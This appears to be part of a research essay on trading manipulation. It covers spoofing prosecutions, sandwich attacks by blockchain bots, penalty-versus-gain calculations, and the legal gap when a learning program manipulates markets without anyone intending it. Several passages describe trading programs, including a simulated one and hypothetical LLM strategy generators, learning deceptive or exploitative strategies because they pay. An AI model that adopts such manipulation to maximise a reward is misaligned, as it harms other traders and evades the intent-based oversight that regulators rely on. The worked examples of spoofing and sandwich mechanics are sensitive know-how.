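In nearly every well-documented spoofing case, somebody intended the manipulation. That may be because manipulation usually starts with people, but American prosecutors would also have trouble bringing any other kind of case. The 2010 law against spoofing in futures markets covers orders placed "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", so prosecutors need a defendant who had that intent. Court records are therefore a poor guide to how often manipulation arises unplanned, but they are much better evidence of how it spreads among real traders, how long it lasts and whether it is profitable.

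### A program built as a decoy

In 2011 Michael Coscia, the owner of Panther Energy Trading in New Jersey, used two programs he had commissioned, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, recounts the testimony of their designer, Jeremiah Park, who said that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to pump the market. Park took this to mean that the programs should get a reaction from other traders' algorithms.

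Coscia ran the programs for about ten weeks. They traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In one round of copper trading, the software offered five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price. It then placed large bids at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, which made demand appear to be rising, and somebody bought the five contracts. To buy them back, it bid $3.2750 for five contracts and displayed offers to sell 184 contracts, first at $3.2770 and then at $3.2765. Once it had bought the five contracts, it cancelled the large offers. The round took about two-thirds of a second.

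A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the profit before fees was

$$5 \times 25{,}000 \times \$0.0005 = \$62.50$$

Coscia repeated such rounds tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders, and made $1.4 million.

Coscia's false bids were usually better than anyone else's, unlike those in the first section's example of a spoof, which sat behind the best bid. *In the Matter of Panther Energy Trading LLC and Michael J. Coscia* (2013), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, gives an example from crude oil. While offering 17 contracts at $85.29 a barrel, Coscia's program placed larger bids at $85.26, $85.27 and $85.28, each above every other trader's bid. Bids like these raise the best bid directly, but they are first in line to trade if a seller arrives. At times Coscia's large orders put up to $50 million at risk.

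To limit that risk, the software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds. It also cancelled them if one began to trade, or once the small order had traded completely. As a result, 35.61 percent of Coscia's small orders on CME Group's exchanges ended in a trade, compared with 0.08 percent of the large ones. Fewer than 1 percent of his large orders stayed in the book for more than a second, while 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders did.

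A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence. He objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders anyway. Judge Ripple replied that legitimate traders cancel because of something that happens after they place an order, whereas Coscia always meant to cancel his large orders.

Coscia told the CFTC that he got the idea from years of watching the screen, where he noticed that more trading happened when one side of the market was larger than the other. Cartea and colleagues measured roughly the same pattern in Nasdaq stocks, and a learning program could find it too. When the CFTC asked why the software protected only the large orders from being filled, Coscia answered, "That's just how it was programmed." This was hard to believe, because he had asked for a decoy. The owner of a program trained by Q-learning could give the same answer truthfully,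 and that program's trading record might look almost identical to Coscia's.

### The trader and the programmer

Navinder Sarao traded stock index futures from his parents' house in London. His software kept several large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so they rarely traded. The software changed such orders more than 19,000 times on May 6, 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. The CFTC argued that Sarao had contributed to the crash, although several economists doubt that his orders mattered much. He pleaded guilty in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British jail and a year of home confinement.

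Sarao had also hired Jitesh Thakkar, whose Chicago company built him a program with a "back of book" function. The function kept changing the size of Sarao's orders, which sent them to the back of the queue at their price, so that other people's orders would trade before his. The Justice Department charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with helping Sarao to spoof. At trial in 2019, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy before the jury began deliberating. The jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

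Thakkar's trial suggests how hard it is to convict someone who wrote useful code for a manipulator, even though prosecutors had Sarao, who admitted what the code was for. If a firm trained a program to maximize profit and the program learned to keep its large orders at the back of the queue, the firm would have programmers like Thakkar but no trader like Sarao who intended the manipulation.

### Spoofing learned from colleagues

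The most expensive spoofing case had little to do with automation. In September 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its precious metals and Treasury bond traders. According to the Justice Department's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million* (2020), the metals traders spoofed tens of thousands of times between 2008 and 2016, and the Treasuries traders thousands of times. The CFTC (2020) found that the heads of both desks took part.

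Three of the metals traders, Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak and Christopher Jordan, entered their orders by hand. Judge Kirsch (2025), in *United States v. Michael Nowak*, describes how spoofing passed from one trader to the next. John Edmonds, who sat beside Smith and Nowak, testified that they spoofed several times a day and taught him to do it. Another colleague, Christian Trunz, called Smith his mentor. Corey Flaum had worked next to Smith at Bear Stearns, a bank that JPMorgan bought in 2008, and testified that Smith's trades were "carbon copies" of Flaum's own spoofing.

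Traders also took spoofing from one employer to another. Smith came to JPMorgan when it bought Bear Stearns, and Trunz admitted spoofing at JPMorgan and at a second firm. Fortune (2020) reported that five traders on JPMorgan's Treasuries desk discussed their strategy openly in chats, and that one wrote six times that he was "spoofing" the market.

Copying was probably easy because the results were visible so quickly. In 100 episodes that a finance expert analyzed for the trial, nearly all of Smith's and Nowak's genuine orders traded and almost none of the false ones did.

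| Trader | Share of genuine orders that traded | Share of false orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia, on CME exchanges | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% |

The percentages for Smith and Nowak count contracts rather than orders, so they aren't strictly comparable with Coscia's, but they suggest that two people clicking by hand could avoid accidental trades almost as well as software that reacted in milliseconds. Accidents still happened occasionally, and Trunz once saw Smith throw his glasses at the screen after a false order traded.

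The jury convicted Smith and Nowak of fraud, spoofing and attempted price manipulation but acquitted them of conspiracy, and prosecutors then dropped the conspiracy charge against Jordan. The acquittal is consistent with a practice that spread from desk to desk without anyone planning to spread it, though it shows only that the evidence of conspiracy fell short. Competition and copying can explain why so many people at JPMorgan spoofed, but each trader knew what the orders were for and placed them intentionally.

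The evidence on pay is weaker. Jordan told the FBI that he spoofed partly to get good prices for his boss. After compliance staff warned the desk to stop, Edmonds heard Smith say, "There goes the business." The Justice Department lists reforms the bank later made, including considering employees' commitment to compliance when deciding pay and promotions, which suggests that the bank had given it little weight before. None of these documents shows how much of anyone's bonus came from spoofing.

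Congress outlawed spoofing in futures markets in 2010, but JPMorgan's traders kept spoofing for another six years. The CFTC found that the bank failed to stop them despite internal surveillance alerts, questions from CME and the CFTC, and a complaint from one of its own traders. At the first section's example removal rate of 3 percent a month, a practice would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting eight years, as this one did. JPMorgan was probably an extreme case, since the longest schemes do the most damage and attract the largest penalties, but it shows that removal rates can evidently be very low.

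The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Tower Research Capital, a high-frequency trading firm in New York. In 2019 it agreed to pay $67.4 million because three traders on one of its teams had spoofed stock index futures thousands of times between March 2012 and December 2013.

Some manipulators recruited helpers outside any firm. Aleksandr Milrud, a Canadian day trader, pleaded guilty in 2015 to recruiting and coordinating overseas traders who placed and cancelled stock orders, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). Jiali Wang of Massachusetts conspired with traders in China and the United States and had to forfeit $7.75 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weymouth Man Sentenced for Market Manipulation Conspiracy*.

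### Pushing the price with real trades

Athena Capital Research, another New York high-frequency firm, manipulated closing prices without placing false orders. Nasdaq sets every stock's closing price in an auction at the end of each day. When the auction had too many buyers, Athena would agree to sell to them, but first buy the shares it needed. Its algorithm, which the firm called Gravy, made many of those purchases in the last two seconds before the auction, pushing up the price at which Athena was about to sell.

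Suppose Athena has agreed to sell 10,000 shares in the auction and has already bought 6,000 of them at $20.00. In the last two seconds, it buys the other 4,000 at an average of $20.03, which drives the price to $20.05. If the auction closes at that price, Athena makes 5 cents on each of the 6,000 shares and 2 cents on each of the 4,000, or $380 in total. If the price had stayed at $20.00, it would have made nothing.

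The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in 2014 that Athena had done this in thousands of stocks over six months in 2009, often accounting for more than 70 percent of trading in a stock just before the close. Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Of the cases here, Athena's comes closest to manipulation that could have arisen by accident. Supplying shares to an auction with more buy orders than sell orders is legitimate and useful, and any program that does it must buy the shares at some point. An optimizer that adjusted only the timing of those purchases might well have moved them into the last two seconds on its own. But the SEC had emails in which Athena's employees called the effect on prices "owning the game", so they knew the strategy moved prices and kept using it.

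JPMorgan's metals traders sometimes had a similar incentive. The bank held barrier options, whose payoff depends on whether a price crosses a certain level, and the traders occasionally traded to push the price across that level or keep it from crossing. Shearer and Rauterberg's simulated benchmark manipulator responded to the same kind of outside stake.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 an appeals court upheld the convictions of Smith, Nowak and Jordan. They had argued that spoofing isn't fraud, because whoever traded with them received the contract they had paid for. Judge Kirsch rejected this argument, reasoning that spoofers imply a willingness to trade that they don't have. The CFTC's separate lawsuit against Smith and Nowak ended that December, and Smith had to pay $200,000, according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*.

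Most of the newer spoofing cases involve individuals operating where there is little trading. *How One Trader's Spoofing Scheme Cost Him $357K in Penalties* (Chmiel, 2025) reports that Ryan Cole agreed to pay more than $357,000 over false orders in thinly traded options. *This Medical Resident's "Fast Trading" Strategy Just Cost Him Over $500K* (Chmiel, 2025) describes a trader who allegedly made nearly $374,000 by using the accounts of friends and relatives to spoof stocks outside normal hours.

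The SEC (2026) alleged that Mingran Wang, a California fund manager, spoofed more than 150 thinly traded American Depositary Receipts from 2021 to 2024. These are certificates that let Americans trade foreign companies' shares. Thin trading helped him because even a small false order made up a large part of the visible supply or demand. On two days in January 2023, he allegedly accounted for all the trading in one security. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts more than 3,000 instances of spoofing and about $1.3 million in proceeds, or roughly $430 per instance.

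Mingran Wang placed the false orders through one broker and the genuine ones through another, so neither broker could see the whole pattern. According to the government, notes on his computer said that the most important thing was to hide, and that he should randomize the pattern, switch between securities and trade less often even if it cost him money. The simulated spoofer in Wang and Wellman's study also gave up profit to evade detectors. Mingran Wang pleaded guilty in June 2026. According to the SEC's complaint (2026), he had already told regulators that his hedge fund had been liquidated.

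Large schemes still occur. In January 2025 a court entered a final judgment against Xiaosong Wang for his part in a scheme that covered more than 3,900 securities, according to the SEC (2025). The Justice Department (2026) announced the conviction of Andrew Left, a short seller who profits when share prices fall, in a $21 million scheme. Prosecutors accused Left of publishing misleading recommendations and then quickly trading against them. Byrd's social media trader also learned to profit from slanted posts, but that finding did not require proof of intent.

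In all of these cases, the authorities blamed a person who knew what the orders or posts were supposed to do.

### How penalties compare with gains

Suppose manipulation earns a firm $g$, and the firm has to pay a total of $T$ if it gets caught, including giving back the gain. If the chance of getting caught is $p$, the expected profit is $g - pT$. Manipulation therefore pays on average if

$$p < \frac{g}{T}$$

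The table applies this to the four cases with the clearest numbers. The gain is the amount the CFTC ordered each defendant to give up.

| Case | Approximate length | Gain | Total payment | Manipulation pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | 10 weeks | $1.4 million | $2.8 million | 50% |
| Sarao | 5 years | $12.9 million | $38.6 million | 33% |
| JPMorgan | 8 years | $172 million | $920 million | 19% |
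| Tower Research | 21 months | $10.5 million | $67.4 million | 16% |

Coscia's row includes only the CFTC's order. British regulators and CME also penalized him, and IR Magazine's *High-frequency trader fined for market manipulation* (2013) put the total at $5.8 million, which would lower his threshold to 24 percent. That total probably counts some money twice, because the CFTC let him deduct what he had already paid CME.

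Nobody knows how often spoofers get caught. If the chance is one in ten, all four schemes had a positive expected profit, and if it is one in four, only Coscia's and Sarao's did. These calculations leave out prison, legal costs and lost careers, which may well deter people more than fines do. Coscia's settlement also banned him from trading for a year, but one CFTC commissioner wanted a much longer ban to deter others (Chilton, 2013, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton*).

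The person who profits from spoofing also often doesn't pay the penalty. JPMorgan's shareholders bore most of the $920 million, years after the traders had collected their pay. For most of those eight years, a manager who compared traders by their profits would have had a reason to favor the spoofers. This resembles Section 2's example of a fine as a hidden tail risk, except that some of JPMorgan's managers were involved in the spoofing.

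Victims lost more than the manipulators gained. The CFTC ordered JPMorgan to pay $312 million in restitution, about 1.8 times its gain, and Tower to pay about three times its gain. In Byrd's simulation, when the spoofing program placed its largest bids, it gained less than 1 percent of what traders who read the order book lost. Real victims may lose less than the simulated ones because they can stop trading or change their strategy. The CFTC's estimates of gains and losses are also rough.

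### Why unintended manipulation would rarely reach a court

Because prosecutors must prove intent, convictions can greatly overrepresent intended spoofing. As an invented example, suppose the owners of 100 programs want them to spoof, and another 100 programs learned to spoof unprompted. If prosecutors convict someone in 20 percent of the intended cases and 1 percent of the unintended ones, they will win 20 intended cases and one unintended case. About 95 percent of convictions would then involve intended manipulation, although only half of the spoofing programs were intended to spoof. It would not be unusual for 30 convictions in a row to involve intended manipulation, since the chance of that is (20/21)³⁰, or 23 percent.

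The record of spoofing cases would look much the same whether or not any program had learned to spoof, so it is weak evidence either way. Some civil rules on manipulation accept recklessness in place of intent, but they still require evidence about what a person knew or ignored.

Direct evidence of intent is rare, so courts let juries infer it from trading patterns. But the most damaging evidence in these cases usually came from what people said or wrote. Park repeated what his client had asked for, Edmonds described what his colleagues had taught him, and Mingran Wang kept notes. A firm whose program learned to spoof by trial and error might have no such witnesses or documents, at least until somebody noticed what the program was doing and decided to leave it running.

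The record also overrepresents crude or careless spoofers. Coscia also traded on the Intercontinental Exchange, where he made 96 percent of all cancellations in Brent oil futures during the two months he used his software. A compliance director there testified that no other trader they had examined canceled small and large orders at such different rates. A spoofer who varied the size of false orders and let a few of them trade would be harder to notice.

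### Measuring spoofing without knowing who meant it

Researchers can avoid the question of intent by searching order data for spoofing patterns. In "Microstructure-based manipulation" (2013), Eun Jung Lee, Kyong Shik Eom and Kyung Suh Park did this with Korea Exchange data that identified individual accounts. They counted an order as spoofing if it was at least twice the average size of the previous day's orders and at least six price steps from the market, and if the same account then placed an order on the opposite side and withdrew the first one.

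At the time, the exchange published the total quantity of all waiting bids and offers. A huge bid far below the market price therefore made demand look strong, with almost no risk of being filled. Lee, Eom and Park found that traders used such orders to make substantial extra profits, mainly in volatile stocks of small companies.

The pattern alone could include innocent orders, such as a large low bid from someone who later changed their mind. But when the exchange stopped publishing the totals, these orders became much rarer. The change came close to running the first section's test for functional deception in practice, because other traders could no longer see the misleading signal. Innocent bidders would have had little reason to stop, so many of the orders had probably persisted because they misled people. This is about the strongest evidence of functional deception that a real market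 can provide. It doesn't show whether any program had found the trick without being told, and the spoofers in Korea two decades ago were presumably people acting deliberately.

Timothée Fabre and Damien Challet studied cryptocurrency exchanges in "Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books" (2025). They trained a neural network to predict how prices move after a new order, based on its size and its distance from the best price. They used it to calculate whether a trader could expect to profit from the price response by placing a given order and cancelling it. They found that 31 percent of large orders over four days in December 2024 could have been used to spoof the market.

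The 31 percent figure, like Cartea and colleagues' figures for Nasdaq, measures the opportunity for spoofing, not the share of large orders that were spoofs. The calculation doesn't depend on why anyone placed an order, and a genuine buyer's order can move the price just as much as a fake one. Real news behind genuine orders may also inflate the figure. Still, the finding implies that a learning program on such an exchange could often be rewarded for placing large orders and withdrawing them.

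There seems to be no reliable estimate of how common spoofing is across modern markets. Public order data usually don't identify accounts, so researchers can't tell whether the trader who cancelled a large bid had also just sold. Exchanges and regulators can often link the two orders, but they may miss a trader who splits them between brokers, as Mingran Wang did.

### Has a learning program been caught?

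There appears to be no documented case of a learning program discovering manipulation by itself in a conventional market. Coscia and Sarao ordered software for a strategy they already had in mind. The JPMorgan traders whose convictions the court upheld spoofed without a trading algorithm, and Athena's employees understood what their algorithm did to closing prices. None of these defendants claimed that a program had taught itself to spoof.

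To document such a case, investigators would need the program's reward and training records, its earlier versions, and messages showing what its developers knew and when. They could also run the first section's test for functional deception by retraining the program in a simulated market where nobody reads the order book. Firms keep these records and messages private. A firm that found its program spoofing could delete the program without telling anyone, and would have good reasons to.

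The absence of cases is still weak evidence that crude spoofing by learning programs isn't common on the large regulated exchanges. Exchanges look for suspicious patterns before anyone has established intent, and a program that cancelled nearly all its large orders just after its small ones traded would look a lot like Coscia's. If there were many such programs, some firm would probably have argued publicly that nobody meant its program to spoof. Subtler manipulation, or spoofing in small markets with little surveillance, could easily have gone unnoticed.

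## What do trading bots on public blockchains show?

Anyone can watch a trading strategy spread on a public blockchain, whereas it took a criminal trial to reveal how spoofing spread among JPMorgan's traders. A blockchain is a shared ledger, maintained by many independent computers, that records every completed trade along with the address that sent it and the fee paid. Starting a bot requires no license or broker, rivals can study a successful bot's trades, and the authorities have rarely intervened. If competition spreads exploitative trading, the spread should be visible here. The main gap in the record is that addresses don't carry names, so one operator using several addresses can look like several operators.

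### A sandwich, step by step

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. In the original design, each transaction waits in a public queue, where any bot can read it, until it is added to a block. Whoever assembles the block decides the transaction order and usually favors transactions with higher fees. A bot that sees a large purchase in the queue can therefore pay a higher fee to trade just before it.

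Unlike the exchanges on which Fabre and Challet looked for spoofing opportunities, many blockchain exchanges have no order book. Customers trade with a pool, which is a program that holds two assets and sets prices by a formula. In a common version, leaving out fees, a buyer who pays $d$ dollars into a pool of $x$ dollars and $y$ tokens receives $t$ tokens, where

$$(x+d)(y-t) = xy$$

Each purchase leaves the pool with more dollars and fewer tokens, so the next buyer pays a higher price.

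Suppose a pool holds 100,000 dollars and 100,000 tokens, and a customer submits an order to spend 10,000 dollars on tokens. Without interference, the customer would get 9,091 tokens. In a sandwich attack, a bot buys tokens just before the customer does and sells them just after.

| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 | |
| Bot spends $5,000 | 105,000 | 95,238 | 4,762 tokens |
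| Customer spends $10,000 | 115,000 | 86,957 | 8,282 tokens |
| Bot sells its 4,762 tokens | 109,029 | 91,718 | $5,971 |

The bot makes 971 dollars before fees, and the customer gets about 9 percent fewer tokens. Customers can limit this loss by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. If this customer set a minimum of 9,000, the bot could spend only about 528 dollars beforehand and would make about 110 dollars.

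This is front-running, or trading ahead of an order that one knows is coming. Unlike spoofing, it doesn't require anyone to believe something false, because the bot's purchase is real and the customer has already sent the order. A sandwich therefore works even on a customer who isn't watching the market, while a spoof makes money only if other traders react to it.

Sandwiching should also be easier for a program to discover than spoofing, which it can't learn from historical data. To practice sandwiching, the program needs only a recorded order and the pool's formula.

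### From fee auctions to private channels

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) gave the first detailed account of these bots. It concentrated on arbitrage, in which a bot buys an asset where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive. In one case, somebody offered ten times the market rate for an obscure token, apparently because of a typing error. A bot bought the token from another trader and sold it to the bidder in a single transaction.

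Bots that detected the same opportunity bid against each other for priority. In one auction, a bot raised its fee rate from 25.00 to 28.75 within 31 milliseconds, and 55 milliseconds later its rival bid 28.81. Daian and colleagues estimated that bots had earned at least $6 million from the simplest kind of riskless arbitrage alone. They introduced the term "miner extractable value", now usually called "maximal extractable value" or MEV, for the profit available to whoever controls the order of transactions.

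*Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (2024) later identified 9.4 million instances of such profit-taking. By then, bots were abandoning the public queue for private channels to the firms that assemble blocks. Fewer than 40 percent of their attempts through the public queue succeeded, and they still paid fees for the failed ones.

Customers also moved to private submission. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of Ethereum trades visible in the public queue fell from 60 percent in mid-2023 to under 20 percent in mid-2026. It also cites a finding from *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) that 40 percent of sandwich victims switch to private submission within 60 days. Real victims therefore adapt, unlike the order book readers in Byrd's simulation, though many do so slowly.

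### Who keeps the money

The largest profits are now on Solana, a faster blockchain that sends transactions to upcoming block producers instead of a public queue. Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million sandwiches there between July 2023 and June 2026. The 8,631 bots responsible kept about 345 million dollars after fees. That averages about 40,000 dollars per bot, but about 27 percent of the bots carried out 93 percent of the attacks. On Ethereum's public queue, 195 bots made 1.79 million sandwiches, and one bot made 55 percent of them.

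An unintended side effect of Ethereum's design shows how competition affects these profits. The network occasionally discards a block after publishing it, which exposes any private orders inside. Some of those orders then also appear in the public queue, where many bots see them, while others are visible only to bots that monitor discarded blocks.

| Where bots could see the order | Share of gross profit paid in fees | Median profit per attack |
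|---|---|---|
| Only in the discarded block | 11% | $37.31 |
| Also in the public queue | 76% | $0.01 |

The two groups of orders may differ in other ways, and the comparison covers only 1,178 attacks. Still, it suggests that when many bots can attack the same customer, they bid away nearly all the profit, which goes to whoever assembles or adds the block. The customer gets a worse price whether or not the bots compete.

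A few operators dominate even though strategies seem easy to copy. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared two kinds of trading on Ethereum between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026.

| | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses doing arbitrage | 914 | 3,749 |
| Share of arbitrage by the 50 most active | 80% | 50% |
| Addresses doing sandwiches | 207 | 133 |
| Share of sandwich trades by the 50 most active | 99.5% | 98.1% |
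| Sandwich transactions | 468,934 | 126,651 |

Arbitrage requires little beyond code and public information, and AI tools have made code easy to write. Sandwiching also requires seeing orders early and having access to the firms that assemble blocks. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) warns that concentration can reinforce itself, because dominant bots become those firms' preferred partners. A rival can therefore know how a sandwich bot trades and still be unable to earn its profits.

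Even in arbitrage, many bots lose money. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) found that 75 percent of Ethereum's MEV bots were profitable when it counted only their successful trades, and 73 percent after it subtracted further costs. Those costs mattered much more on Optimism and Base, two cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, where the number of profitable bots in one speculative group fell from 7,774 to 2,454.

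### How long bots last

There seems to be no good estimate of how long a typical bot survives, but the activity dates in the study by Heimbach and colleagues give some idea. Seven Ethereum bots specialized in sandwiching private orders, and the median one was active in two calendar months. On Tron, another blockchain, the median for twelve bots was 16 months. The study counts only bots that made at least 100 sandwiches, most of them profitable, so it leaves out those that failed quickly. It also ended while several bots were still running.

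A bot may be retired even though its strategy still works. Similar code and shared funding suggest that one operator controlled all seven Ethereum bots. Six of them took over from one another, often within a week, and the operator was active for about two years. Counting each retired bot as a business failure would greatly overestimate how strongly this market selects against sandwiching. The operator still knew how to find private orders, and a new bot could use that knowledge immediately.

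### Sandwiching spreads on Solana

Solana is the clearest case of an exploitative strategy spreading. The first Solana sandwich in the study dates from August 2023, and within about six months bots were carrying out more than 100,000 sandwiches a day. At the time, software from the company Jito gave bots a feed of many pending transactions, which Jito closed in March 2024. The Solana Foundation and two large staking services later withdrew financial support from block producers that they believed were helping attackers.

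| Period begins with | Bots | Attacks per day | Attacks directly around the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of study, July 2023 | 386 | 9,000 | 54% |
| Jito closes its feed, March 2024 | 287 | 28,000 | 87% |
| First withdrawal of support, June 2024 | 2,082 | 46,000 | 84% |
| Second withdrawal, February 2025 | 4,256 | 26,000 | 18% |
| Third withdrawal, October 2025 | 3,115 | 20,000 | 1% |

The periods differ in length, so the numbers of bots aren't strictly comparable. But attacks continued despite every countermeasure. As it became harder to place trades directly before and after a victim's, bots spread their trades over several blocks. Some also split their sales or used a second account, probably to avoid detection.

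None of this shows that the bots adapted by themselves. Operators could read the same announcements as everyone else and rewrite their programs.

Researchers can also mistake other trades for sandwich attacks. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined apparent sandwiches on public networks that run on top of Ethereum but hide pending orders, and found that the median one lost money. Most were better explained by arbitrage or other trading than by deliberate attacks. Heimbach and colleagues found only four bots making real attacks on Base, and together they made about 2,400 dollars in three years.

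### Traps for bots

People sometimes deceive sandwich bots, which rarely need to use deception themselves. In June 2026, jaredfromsubway.eth, one of Ethereum's best-known bots, lost about $7.5 million. Oramas (2026), in *Sandwich-Bot Slayer*, reports that the bot had been tied to about 70 percent of Ethereum's sandwich attacks.

According to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot*, the attacker spent several weeks creating 66 counterfeits of well-known tokens and fake pools for trading them. The trades looked profitable to the bot, but to make them it had to give the attacker's contracts permission to spend some of its real tokens. In small test trades, the contracts used up that permission as expected. Later, the attacker used permissions the bot had granted to take its money in a single transaction.

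The counterfeit tokens were false signals, and they worked because the bot's rule for recognizing an opportunity had been profitable so often. Traders that read the order book are vulnerable to spoofers for the same reason. But a person planned this deception, so it isn't evidence that bots learn to deceive each other.

The Peraire-Bueno case involved a more elaborate trap. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT, made about 25 million dollars from sandwich bots in 12 seconds in April 2023. They ran validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks to Ethereum. Prosecutors described the scheme roughly as follows:

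1. The brothers submitted purchases of rarely traded tokens as bait, and the bots arranged to buy the same tokens first.
2. When one of their validators was due to add the block, the brothers exploited a bug in a relay, a service that is supposed to hide a block's contents until the validator commits to it.
3. They then substituted a block in which the bots still bought, but the brothers sold instead of buying. The bots were left with tokens they could hardly sell.

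The government charged them in May 2024 with offenses including wire fraud and money laundering conspiracy. A jury deadlocked in November 2025. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them because prosecutors hadn't shown any material misrepresentation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Prosecutors probably can't appeal, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that an acquittal by a judge after a deadlocked jury is final.

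The brothers had sent the relay some false data, but Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that the false fields did not affect the relay's behavior. Clarke also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct." Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that she compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg. Eisenberg had driven up the price of a token in 2022 and borrowed heavily against it, and a judge overturned the resulting convictions in 2025.

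The bait closely resembled a spoof, because the brothers never meant those purchases to go through and the bots lost money by trading as if they would. It therefore fits the first section's definition of a deceptive signal, even though the brothers were acquitted of fraud. The ruling suggests that the fraud statutes, at least, will remove few such strategies from these markets.

### Did anyone intend it?

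Sandwiching on Solana meets most of the first section's requirements for unintended manipulation: it was profitable, it became more common, and countermeasures didn't remove it fast enough. It doesn't meet the requirement that nobody introduce it deliberately, because owners build sandwich bots to do it. The bots' trades also exploit the order of transactions more than anyone's beliefs.

Wu provides some indirect evidence that the bots follow fixed programs. On days when AI coding services had an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer addresses than usual released new trading contracts on Ethereum, but existing bots kept trading as before. AI apparently helps people write these programs but doesn't make the split-second trading decisions.

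That could still lead to strategies nobody chose. Wu mentions systems in which several language models write, test and refine trading strategies on a copy of the blockchain. If such a system ranked strategies only by profit, it would rank a sandwich attack above arbitrage whenever the attack earned more.

A simpler kind of bot already acts on opportunities its owner didn't foresee. "Ethereum is a Dark Forest", a 2020 essay by Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos, describes bots that look for any profitable transaction in the public queue of pending transactions, copy it and substitute their own address, all without the owner needing to know what the transaction does.

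A bot of this kind may have taken part in a theft in November 2026, when somebody exploited a flaw in an investment program called sBOLD. According to Radar Digital's *Ethereum*, a bot copied the attack and took 1.91 million of the 3.42 million dollars lost. It spent much of this on priority for its transactions, and the firms that assemble blocks received 1.78 million dollars, more than the original attacker did. If the bot was copying any transaction that made money, its owner may have learned about the theft only afterwards.

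Such a bot would probably not learn to spoof, because it copies only transactions that are profitable on their own, and a false bid is not. The Q-learning program that gave no weight to future rewards did not place false bids for a similar reason.

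## Can law and market design make unintended manipulation unprofitable?

The charges against the Peraire-Bueno brothers failed, and the market where they traded had no rule against what they did. Regulated exchanges have such rules, but these affect a program trained solely on profit only if they change the profit it learns from or what its owners are willing to run.

### What the rules ask about a cancelled order

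*Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets* reproduces the subsection of the 2010 law that bans spoofing in futures markets, along with two other practices. In 2013 guidance, the CFTC explained what it must show about a trader's state of mind for each practice.

| Practice | Required state of mind |
|---|---|
| Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest bid | None |
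| Disrupting trading in the closing period | Recklessness |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before it trades |

The CFTC says that recklessness is not enough to violate the spoofing rule. Recklessness means conduct so careless that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. If a firm releases a program after hardly any testing and the program learns to spoof, the firm has not broken the rule, even if releasing the program was reckless.

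The same false bids from the same program could put its owner in breach at the close but not at noon. The closing period is roughly when an exchange determines the settlement price, and the CFTC says that even unfilled bids can disrupt that period by sending false signals. The CFTC also has a 2011 rule against deceptive trading, which is broader than the spoofing rule and covers reckless conduct.

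Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, an order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The trader can escape liability by showing that the order had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. The basic definition doesn't mention intent, although the EU's list of warning signs does. Criminal penalties, which come under a separate directive, require intent.

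Other European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to look for problems in advance, by testing their programs outside the live market and checking that the programs don't behave in unintended ways. They must also monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation, review their systems every year and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

These tests should catch a program that already spoofs, because its large bids and quick cancellations would show up in the test records. They are less likely to catch a program that keeps learning after its release, because it could pass and then learn to spoof later. Nobody has a reliable count of spoofing in Europe or America, so it is hard to say which approach deters more of it.

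### Who is responsible when nobody wanted it?

Gregory Scopino warned in "Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?" (2015) that laws based on a trader's state of mind might not cover automated systems. "The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?", by Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, applies this worry to programs that learn. A program rewarded only for profit can learn a manipulative strategy, as one did in the benchmark simulation by Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman. The program has no intent that a court would recognize, and if its owners didn't intend manipulation either, no one has committed an offence that requires intent.

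Practicing lawyers have begun to discuss the same gap. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) notes that intent is difficult to prove when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) describes AI agents as a direct threat to a doctrine based on a person's intent to mislead the market.

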